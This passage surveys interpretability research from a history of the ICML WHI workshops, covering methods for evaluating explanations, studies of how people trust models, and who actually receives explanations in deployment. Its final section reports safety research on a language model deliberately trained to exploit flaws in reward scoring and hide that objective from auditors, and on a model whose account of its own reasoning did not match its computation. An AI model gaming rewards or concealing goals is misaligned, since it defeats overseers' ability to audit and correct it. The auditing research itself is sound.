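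e(M(I)) ≤ δ × e(M)

where e is the expected error on the task. A δ below 1 means that the information helped, and the closer δ is to 0, the more it helped.

One of their cases predicts people's medical costs. The target was a linear model using 32 broad groups of diagnoses, with an average error of 103.64% of mean spending. A selection procedure picked 19 finer-grained diagnosis variables for it, and the error fell to 95.83%, which gives a δ of 0.925. In another case the target was an engineer at a chip factory, who read a list of at most four rules learned from production data, noticed a problem with some gas flows and fixed it. The share of wafers within specification rose from 80% to 81%, so the error fell from 20% to 19%, which gives a δ of 0.95.

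This definition makes interpretability measurable but changes what the word means, since the linear model had no understanding of medical costs. The definition also does not require that there be a black-box model to explain, so a procedure could score well while giving a false account of the model it was supposed to describe. Faithfulness needs a separate test because the definition measures only how useful a procedure is to one recipient on one task.

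In *Challenges for Transparency*, Weller (2017) asks who benefits from transparency, using the term more broadly than Lipton to cover almost any information about a system, including post-hoc explanations. Weller distinguishes the audience of an explanation from its beneficiary. For example, a shop that explains a recommendation may simply want the customer to buy. Even if it gives only faithful explanations, it can choose the one that sells best.

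An explanation may persuade people even if it tells them nothing. In a 1978 study that Weller cites, researchers tried to jump the queue for a library photocopier. When they gave no reason, 60% of people let them in. This rose to 94% when they said "because I'm in a rush", and to 93% when they said only "because I have to make copies". A company could use similarly empty explanations to soothe its users.

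Accurate information can also do harm when everyone acts on it. Weller's example is Braess' paradox, in which six cars cross a road network by two routes and each takes 83 units of time. When the drivers learn of a link road between the routes, each picks the fastest way, the shared stretches become congested, and every trip takes 92. In another example, simulated agents that could see one another's tribe evolved to cooperate with their own tribe and cheat outsiders. Publishing every detail of a scoring system may also help people game it.

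None of the measured examples involves an explanation of a machine-learning model, so they show that harm is possible, but not how often it happens. Weller advised remembering what transparency is for. If a self-driving car passes demanding safety tests and very rarely crashes, it may make sense to use the car before anyone fully understands it.

### Should similar inputs get similar explanations?

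In Stockholm, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argued that an explanation should hold for inputs close to the one it explains. Write e(x) for the list of feature scores that a method gives to input x. Their measure of instability at x is

L(x) = max of ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all x′ within distance ε of x

This measure is the largest change in the explanation per unit of change in the input. No particular value is correct, so they used it to compare methods.

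They tested LIME, SHAP and five methods that use a network's internals or cover up parts of the image. LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations for a simple linear classifier, but with a small neural network, the explanations of neighbouring points varied considerably. On handwritten digits, tiny changes to the image affected every method, LIME most of all. In one photograph of a bull mastiff, a barely visible change moved the model's confidence only from 0.7308 to 0.7307 but made the saliency map look quite different. The search for the worst nearby input can miss it, so the measured instability is a lower bound. They allowed 40 evaluations for LIME and SHAP and 200 for the other methods, which, if anything, favoured LIME and SHAP.

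One objection is that a faithful explanation of an unstable model should be unstable too. The mastiff example doesn't fully answer this, even though the model's output hardly moved, because an output can stay nearly constant while its slope changes sharply. For example, the output sin(100x)/1000 never varies by more than 0.002, but its slope swings from +0.1 to −0.1 when x changes by about 0.03. A basic saliency map shows slopes, so it would reverse completely and be correct both times.

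Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola raised this problem themselves and thought the answer depended on the explanation's purpose. An engineer debugging a model wants to see everything that influenced the output, including background noise. Someone trying to learn about the thing being modelled needs the features the model uses consistently, so the explanation may have to be more stable than the model. *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (2023) also warns that the usual stability measures assume a smooth model and can be problematic for models that are not.

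A method can also be stable without being informative. If it gave every input the same scores, L would be 0 and the scores would explain nothing. Some existing methods have a milder form of this problem. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) contains a proof that, for SmoothGrad and a variant of LIME, L is at most the model's steepest gradient divided by 2σ, where σ is the amount of random noise the method adds to the input. More noise therefore guarantees more stability, but the explanation then describes a wider region around the input. In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018), Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola instead changed the model, designing networks to produce stable explanations along with their predictions. Their explanations were much more stable than those from post-hoc methods, but this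 approach can't be used to explain an existing model.

### Removing pixels and retraining

A more direct test of a saliency map is to delete the pixels it marks as important and see whether the model gets worse. The trouble is that a photograph full of holes looks like nothing the model saw in training, and it may fail for that reason alone. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, dealt with this by retraining. Their test, ROAR (for "remove and retrain"), has three steps:

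1. Use the method under test to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images and measure its accuracy.

A better ranking should make accuracy fall further. Hooker and colleagues used ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the photograph collections ImageNet, Birdsnap (birds) and Food 101. They trained five networks for each altered dataset and compared every method with a random choice of pixels.

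The network classified 76.68% of unaltered ImageNet images correctly. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels cut accuracy to 0.5% without retraining, but only to 63.53% with retraining. Most of the drop therefore came from the altered images being unlike the training data, and earlier deletion tests without retraining had mostly measured this effect.

Three widely used methods did worse than random choice on all three datasets: plain gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a black image to the real one. SmoothGrad, which Kim, one of the paper's authors, had helped invent, was no better. It averages the maps from 15 noisy copies of an image. But squaring those maps before averaging them, or taking their variance, beat random choice by a wide margin.

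The three basic methods did worse than random, but squaring a single map, with no averaging, lifted them above random, though only slightly. Squaring can change a ranking only if some scores are negative, so the methods seem to have done badly partly because the test treated strongly negative pixels as the least important ones.

#### Does retraining test the right model?

The main objection is that the retrained network is a different model from the one the map was meant to explain. Hooker and colleagues replied that if accuracy falls, the deleted pixels very probably carried information that the original model used. They conceded that it is harder to interpret a result where accuracy stays the same. Suppose a bird's beak and tail each identify the species, and the original model uses only the beak. A perfectly faithful map highlights the beak. If the beak is deleted and the network retrained,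 it learns to use the tail, accuracy stays high, and the faithful map scores poorly. ROAR is therefore better at measuring where the information in a dataset lies than at measuring faithfulness to a particular model.

Photographs have a lot of this kind of redundancy, because neighbouring pixels resemble each other. Scattered deletions leave most of the information in place, whereas a map that marks one solid region can remove a whole object. Hooker and colleagues noticed that their two winning methods did this. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a direct check of whether smoother maps score better. Two rival methods had scored slightly higher than the paper's own, and the researchers suspected that the rivals' smoother maps were the reason. When they blurred their own maps, the difference disappeared.

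The amount of computation required is another problem. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels of deletion, with three training runs each, for a total of 120 runs. It used the small images of CIFAR-10 because ImageNet would have required too much computation. Integrated gradients satisfies formal requirements much like those behind SHAP but did badly in this test too, so meeting such requirements does not guarantee that a method will find the pixels that matter.

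Researchers have not settled on a replacement. A revised version of *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), which cites work from 2025, reports that ROAR and a related test, ROAD, are persistently biased towards blurry maps. It lists a 2025 paper among the many that have used ROAR as a benchmark, and says the choice of the best metric is still "contentious". At the start of 2026, therefore, a high score on one of these tests was weak evidence that a feature attribution was faithful, especially if nobody had checked what blurring alone would achieve.

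### What people do with an accuracy figure

All the tests so far can run without a human reader. In Stockholm, Ming Yin, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Wallach presented an experiment on how people respond to the simplest information about a model, how often it is right. For the full version, *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019), they recruited 1,994 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each participant read descriptions of 40 real speed dates and guessed whether one person wanted to see the other again. They then saw a model's guess and could change their own.

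Some participants heard nothing about the model's accuracy, while others heard that it had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data. All saw the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from what they had heard about accuracy. Halfway through, everyone learned that the model had been right on 80% of the cases so far.

People who had been told the model was 90% or 95% accurate switched to its answer more often than the others. The stated accuracy accounted for about 6% of the variation in switching before the feedback and 1.4% after it. A bonus of ten cents per correct answer made no detectable difference. In a second experiment, with 757 people, the gap between those told 60% and those told 90% disappeared after participants saw the model get only 55% right, but remained if they saw it get everything right. In a third, with 1,042 people, a claim of 90% had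 more effect than a claim of 50% even after the model performed poorly. Seeing the model perform therefore weakens the effect of a claim but doesn't reliably remove it. Yin and colleagues caution that a doctor making life-or-death decisions might behave differently.

People may be even easier to sway on other tasks. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) reports that when people were trying to spot deception, stating the machine's accuracy raised their trust in it, even when the figure was only 50%. Expressing that figure as a frequency removed nearly all of the effect. These results make trust a poor measure of an explanation's quality, because people's trust responds to claims that have little to do with how well they see the model perform.

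### Six roles

In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) argued that anyone who calls a system interpretable should say for whom. They distinguished six roles, which the table applies to a bank loan.

| Role | In the loan case | What they want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Creator | The lender or an outside developer | How to improve the system |
| Operator | Staff who deal with customers | Whether they are giving it the right inputs |
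| Executor | Senior staff who set the policy | Whether the decisions are good ones |
| Decision-subject | The applicant | Why the bank decided as it did, and how to challenge or change that |
| Data-subject | Earlier applicants whose data trained the model | How the system uses their data |
| Examiner | A regulator or ombudsman | Whether the system complies with the rules |

One person can have several roles, and it isn't always clear who has which. Tomsett and colleagues disagreed among themselves about whether the doctor or the patient is the executor when a system recommends a treatment. People in different roles can also have conflicting interests. A loan applicant wants to know how to lower their risk score, while the lender worries that applicants who know this will game the system. The scheme comes from discussing scenarios, not from experiments, but it helps with the dispute over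 stability because a creator looking for bugs has reason to want unstable details that would confuse an applicant.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin's invited talk in Stockholm was about recent algorithms for building interpretable models. That November, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argued that for decisions in areas such as health care and criminal justice, researchers should give up post-hoc explanation and design models that people can understand from the start. Rudin argued that explaining black boxes perpetuates bad practice and could do catastrophic harm.

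Rudin argues that if an explanation matched the black-box model everywhere, we could use the explanation as the model and discard the black box. If the explanation does not match everywhere, it is wrong for some people, and we may not know which. The Stockholm results support this argument, since researchers could not agree on how to tell a faithful attribution from an unfaithful one. The pneumonia model supports Rudin's other claim, that a readable model need not be less accurate.

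Rudin later proposed that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives without proving that no interpretable model has similar accuracy. Such a proof is very hard to produce. *Interpretable Machine Learning: Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges* (2021) restates the rule and acknowledges that black boxes would then rarely, if ever, be used for such decisions.

One answer to Rudin is that readable models do not exist for every task, as Ribeiro and colleagues had argued in New York. Rudin's examples of models to replace include some from computer vision, but the evidence for readable models is strongest on tables of meaningful features, such as a patient's age and test results.

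Another answer comes from the experiments in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021). People who saw a clear model with few features were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. People who could see inside the model were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in. This counts against assuming that a readable model makes its users safer. It counts less against Rudin's main argument, because the doctors who spotted the asthma rule were inspecting the model before anyone used it, rather than making quick predictions one patient at a time. The experiment did not test that kind of inspection.

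## The 2019 and 2020 editions and what followed

Rudin had named criminal justice as one area where people should stop using black-box models. A year later, the workshop's longest interpretability session was about a law on pretrial detention, although by then the workshop shared its day with another meeting.

### 2019: a joint workshop

The fourth WHI merged with a workshop on interactive data analysis to form Human in the Loop Learning (HILL), which took place on 14 June 2019. The organisers' only explanation, on ICML's *Human In the Loop Learning (HILL)* (2019) page, was that they had "combined our forces this year".

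WHI had mainly dealt with people trying to understand a model. After the merger, HILL also covered active learning, in which an algorithm picks the examples it most needs a person to label, and that person need not understand the model. The call for papers kept several of WHI's usual topics, including rule learning, generalised additive models and the psychology of how people learn concepts.

The day ran from 8:25 a.m. to 6 p.m. The two sessions labelled "interpretability", an hour of contributed talks and a 75-minute discussion, took up only two and a quarter hours of it. Five invited talks and a poster session for the data-analysis workshop filled the morning. The closing panel consisted of Vittorio Ferrari, Marcin Detyniecki and James Philbin, according to ICML's *Human in the Loop Learning Panel Discussion* (2019).

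Solon Barocas, who studies fairness in automated decisions, and Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI led the discussion of California's Senate Bill 10. The bill, signed in 2018, would have abolished cash bail and had courts rely on assessments of how likely a defendant was to miss a hearing or commit a new offence. Voters rejected it in a November 2020 referendum before it took effect. The bill was a good test case for interpretability because a judge deciding whether to follow a risk score, a defendant disputing it and an official auditing it would each need a different explanation, much as Tomsett and colleagues had argued in Stockholm.

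### Who gets the explanations?

Eckersley also co-wrote *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) with nine other researchers. The paper drew on interviews with roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations to find out who receives explanations in practice. Weller, Umang Bhatt and Alice Xiang, who also worked on the paper, were among WHI's organisers in 2020.

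There were two sets of interviews. Fiddler Labs, a company that sells explanation tools, led about twenty interviews with data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not yet use such tools. Most struggled to find out why a model did badly on certain inputs. Some wanted a warning when new data drifted from the training data, and banks needed material for the internal audits that regulators require. One data scientist whose model used 60 features wondered whether five would work as well.

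The second set covered about thirty people at some twenty organisations, most of them members of the Partnership on AI, and focused on which techniques the organisations had deployed. Feature attribution was by far the most common technique, and Shapley values, which Lundberg and Lee had applied to tree ensembles at the Sydney workshop, were the most common kind. Nobody reported deploying a method that explains a whole model at once.

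The paper lists eight deployments. In five of them, the explanations went to the machine-learning engineers who had built the model. In the other three, they went to loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators. None went to borrowers, policyholders or the people whose posts a moderator might remove.

The interviewees gave several reasons:

- Explanations often disagreed with what experts in the field believed, sometimes because the model had picked up a pattern with no causal basis. An engineer can use that disagreement to find a bug, but few companies would want to show it to a customer.
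- Some explanations take too long to compute while a customer waits.
- A counterfactual explanation, which tells someone what change would have altered the result, may describe a person who could not exist.
- Explanations can leak information about the people in the training data.

These findings are suggestive, but they are not a count of deployed systems. The organisations were not a random sample, some interviewees were professors describing consultancy work, and members of the Partnership on AI were probably more interested in explanations than average. If so, the true share of explanations reaching the public may have been even lower. Bhatt and colleagues also define an "end user" as anyone who consumes a model's output or makes a decision based on it, which puts a clerk using a score in the same group as the applicant it affects. This distinction is clearer in the list of eight deployments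 than in the headline finding.

### The online edition of 2020

The fifth WHI took place online on 17 July 2020, with a special focus on "Interpretability in Practice". ICML called for work on the requirements of particular stakeholders and for experience deploying interpretability at scale. Only one of the five announced speakers, Finale Doshi-Velez, was known mainly for machine learning. The others were Mason Kortz of Harvard Law School's Berkman Klein Center; Donald Rubin, a statistician; Sandra Wachter, who had argued that the GDPR did not contain a right to explanation; and Li Xuchun of the AI office at the Monetary Authority of Singapore, which regulates the country's banks.

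The workshop started at 10 a.m. in central Europe (1 a.m. in California), and ICML's *Workshops Fri* page lists it in a sixteen-hour slot. It overlapped with a separate workshop on law and machine learning, which started half an hour later.

Without a known index of the 2020 papers, readers have to recognise them by a footer naming the workshop.

#### A meeting about outsiders

The paper closest to the year's theme, *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020), came from the same group as the interview study. It reports on a closed, one-day, in-person meeting that the Partnership on AI held in February 2020 on how explanations could reach people outside the companies that build models. WHI accepted the paper as a spotlight and another ICML workshop accepted it as a poster, according to *Multistakeholder Approaches to Explainable Machine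 Learning* (Andrus, Bhatt and Xiang, 2020), an announcement published the day before WHI.

The 33 participants came from five countries, and seven trained facilitators ran the discussions. Fifteen participants were machine learning developers, nine policymakers, six legal experts and three designers. Fifteen worked for companies, twelve for non-profits and six for universities. Mixed groups of five or six first tried to agree on what "explainability" means. The participants then regrouped by field (finance, health care, media and social services) to discuss uses, stakeholders, problems and remedies.

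The definitions differed in wording, but all mentioned the setting in which a model is used, the people with an interest in it, the goal of the explanation, and the need to compress the model into something digestible. One policymaker found the technical community's definition "unsettling" because it described exposing a model's inner workings without specifying the audience or purpose. Lipton had made a similar complaint four years earlier.

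The participants' cases were short, and some were hypothetical. In one real case, an organisation's language models confused Paris Hilton with Hilton Hotels and the city of Paris. Its data scientists had no procedure for finding and correcting the error, so an explanation that revealed it would have been of limited use. Another participant said that front-line officials, such as those who check whether farmers comply with rules, grow sceptical of a model if they cannot overrule its predictions about individuals. Interaction in this sense means being able to correct a model or overrule its predictions, and few post-hoc methods allowed it.

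In the hypothetical rental case, a tool rejects people's applications for a flat and gives them the reasons. Brokers and well-informed applicants use the reasons to improve the next application, while disadvantaged applicants get the same reasons but cannot act on them and keep being rejected. Giving everyone the same accurate explanation might therefore widen the gap between the two groups. One participant suggested simpler models whose explanations people could act on, and the group thought counterfactual explanations would be most useful to people without expertise.

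Acting on an explanation can also make the model wrong. The participants imagined a health model that uses a patient's weight but not their blood pressure. To use invented numbers, suppose that people with high blood pressure have a 20% risk of some illness and everyone else 5%, that weight makes no difference to the risk, and that 80% of heavier patients but only 20% of lighter ones have high blood pressure. A model that sees only weight will correctly give heavier patients an average risk of 17% and lighter ones 8%. Suppose a heavier patient with high blood pressure reads that weight explains their score and loses weight, but their blood pressure stays high. The model now puts their risk at 8% when it is still 20%. One such patient hardly affects the model's overall accuracy, but if doctors make weight loss the standard advice, accuracy falls until someone retrains the model.

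Attribution methods like LIME and SHAP could describe this model perfectly and still lead to the mistake, because they explain the model and the patient wants to know about the illness. The pneumonia rule had the same flaw, but an expert caught it before anyone relied on the rule.

Bhatt and colleagues listed many open problems. There was no agreed way to evaluate an explanation, and automatic scores could easily miss effects such as people believing a false news story more strongly after reading why it is false. Clinicians wanted to know how confident a model was, particularly about rare diseases, but the probabilities that deep networks output often poorly reflect their actual accuracy. Nobody had a general mathematical method to correct a model based on a user's objection to an explanation. Even an update that improves accuracy can make matters worse for staff who have learned when to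 trust the old version.

The paper records the views of 33 invited professionals on one day, so it is more useful for identifying problems than for showing how common they are. No participant was listed as a tenant, patient or benefit claimant, although the paper's main recommendation was to involve the communities that such systems affect.

#### Explanations fitted to the reader

At the fifth WHI, *Sequential Explanations with Mental Model-Based Policies* (Yeung, Joshi and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a system could choose each explanation according to what a person had not yet understood. The researchers recruited 488 people on Mechanical Turk, some of whom completed only part of the study. They showed them two similar-looking handwritten Japanese characters, described as "moon" and "sun" so that participants would not think of them as writing. A small neural network distinguished the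 two with 85% accuracy.

Participants had to predict the network's answers, including its mistakes, on the same twelve images in every round. Between rounds they saw an explanation, either a set of saliency maps or a set of typical examples. Each set illustrated one of four situations: a correct "moon" answer, a correct "sun" answer, or one of the two possible errors. The system chose the situation that the participant had predicted worst in the previous round. A comparison group saw randomly chosen explanations.

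With saliency maps, tailoring the explanations made no visible difference. With typical examples, or a mix of both kinds, people who got tailored explanations had higher average scores than the comparison group. Scores varied a lot from person to person, however, and Yeung and colleagues claim only that tailoring "may" help. Their framework allows a system to learn the best sequence of explanations through reinforcement learning, but the experiment used a fixed rule that looked one step ahead.

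#### Data with a known answer

Feature attributions are hard to check when nobody knows the right answer. In *Towards Ground Truth Explainability on Tabular Data*, Barr, Xu and colleagues (2020) therefore generated artificial tables whose underlying rule they had written themselves. They took the idea from a 2019 image benchmark by Yang and WHI founder Kim that controlled how much each part of a picture mattered.

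In Barr and colleagues' simplest test, only the first of two features determined the outcome. A logistic regression learned weights of 11.98 and 0.04, and SHAP correctly scored the first feature about a hundred times higher than the second. They then made two relevant features correlated, and the SHAP values shrank. This happened because the correlation changed the average output that SHAP uses as its baseline, even though the network had not learned anything different. When they computed the average from the uncorrelated data, the SHAP values returned to their earlier levels.

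Redundant features caused more trouble. The team added two columns that were mixtures of the relevant ones but that the rule did not use. The SHAP values changed substantially, and adding up the pieces did not recover the original scores. Real tables contain many such columns, for example income, salary and tax paid, so a low score for one of them may mean only that SHAP has assigned its contribution to another column.

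One weakness of the method is that researchers know the rule behind the data but not necessarily the rule the model learned. The models in these tests predicted almost perfectly, so the two rules were probably close. Where they differ, a faithful explanation of the model will look like an error. ROAR had a similar problem because it retrained the network. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) still lists this as one of the two main limitations of such tests for tabular data. The other is that some tests work only for particular explanation methods. Six years after the last WHI, researchers were still running broad comparisons of the methods discussed there. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) tested LIME, a version of SHAP and feature removal on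 32 datasets, scoring the explanations for faithfulness, stability and complexity.

*Explaining Creative Artifacts* (Varshney, Rajani and Socher, 2020), a paper at the 2020 workshop, deliberately gives up faithfulness when explaining things like computer-generated recipes. (This is Lav Varshney of Salesforce, not Kush Varshney, the workshop's organiser.) Its method links the ingredients in a chain, in the order that makes each step as easy as possible to follow. For a new spice mixture, it pairs lavender flower with clove because they share three flavour compounds. The program that invented the mixture may not have made that connection, but the paper calls the program's inner workings "irrelevant to the present purpose". That is reasonable for a cook who wants to understand a recipe, though in a credit decision it would be the convincing but false explanation that Lipton had warned about.

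### After the fifth edition

There is no known sixth WHI, and no known statement from the organisers about why the series ended. The second HILL, held at ICML the day after the fifth WHI, emphasised interactive learning for systems such as self-driving cars. HILL continued without WHI at ICML in 2021. The 2021 programme included Chen, Li and colleagues, who responded to Lipton that year.

WHI was one of several workshops on interpretability at ICML in 2020. Another, Extending Explainable AI Beyond Deep Models and Classifiers, accepted the Partnership on AI's paper as a poster. A third covered machine-learning interpretability for scientific discovery (MLI4SD). Its organisers hoped that scientists could learn about nature from models that predict it well, such as one that estimates heart risk from photographs of the retina. They argued that ordinary interpretability relies on common sense,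 whereas scientists can check an interpretation against the structured knowledge of their field. The table compares the stated aims of five workshops at ICML that year.

| Workshop | Who should understand or take part | What they examine | Problems it names |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHI | Lawyers, policymakers, finance experts, medical professionals | Models and their outputs | Errors to find by verifying and debugging |
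| Interpretability for scientific discovery | Scientists | What a model has captured about nature | None; the aim is new insight |
| Law & Machine Learning | Legal researchers, mathematicians, computer scientists | Automated decisions in areas such as policing and welfare | Opacity, bias, manipulation of information |
| Participatory Approaches to Machine Learning | People whom a system affects | The system's goals and design | Designers' power; decisions people cannot contest |
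| HILL | People who teach or work with learning agents | Models and agents during training and use | None; the aim is more accurate, interpretable learning |

The participatory workshop went further than WHI because its organizers wanted affected people to help decide what a system is for, which people cannot do if they only receive an explanation afterwards.

Been Kim's later work moved towards finding new knowledge in models. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Kim, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched the internal activity of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, for patterns absent from human games. They kept the patterns they could teach to a weaker version of the program, then showed example positions to four grandmasters. All four improved at finding AlphaZero's moves in new positions. The sample was small, but the study tested whether people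 learned something from a model's internal activity, which few papers at WHI had done.

### Mechanistic interpretability and safety

Kim's chess study has much in common with mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the internal computations of a trained neural network. That field had its own workshops at ICML in 2024 and NeurIPS in 2025. Broader meetings also continued, including XAI in Action at NeurIPS in 2023 and Actionable Interpretability at ICML in 2025.

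Mechanistic explanations are usually meant for researchers or developers rather than doctors or people refused loans. WHI's standard example of a failure was the pneumonia model, while many people in mechanistic interpretability worry about a capable model that behaves well in tests but pursues some other goal. Their concern is closer to that of the safety researchers who met in another building on the day of the first WHI.

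Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, at Anthropic and elsewhere, tested this use directly in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to exploit known flaws in the scoring systems that developers use to train such models. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its hidden objective, and three found it. Some teams used sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into many parts in the hope that each represents one idea. The three successful teams could also search the training data, while the fourth could only prompt the model, so the result supports giving auditors more access but does not show how much interpretability contributed.

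Other results from 2025 were less encouraging. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* that sparse-autoencoder detectors of harmful requests did worse than a simple linear classifier applied to the same internal activity. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the steps behind individual answers in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, and said their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In one successful case, they found that the network added 36 and 59 by estimating the rough total along one path and working out the last digit along another. When asked for its method, the network instead described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

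A safety assessor could not have learned this from the model's own explanation. But the method works on a quarter of prompts, so failing to find a dangerous mechanism is weak evidence that none exists.
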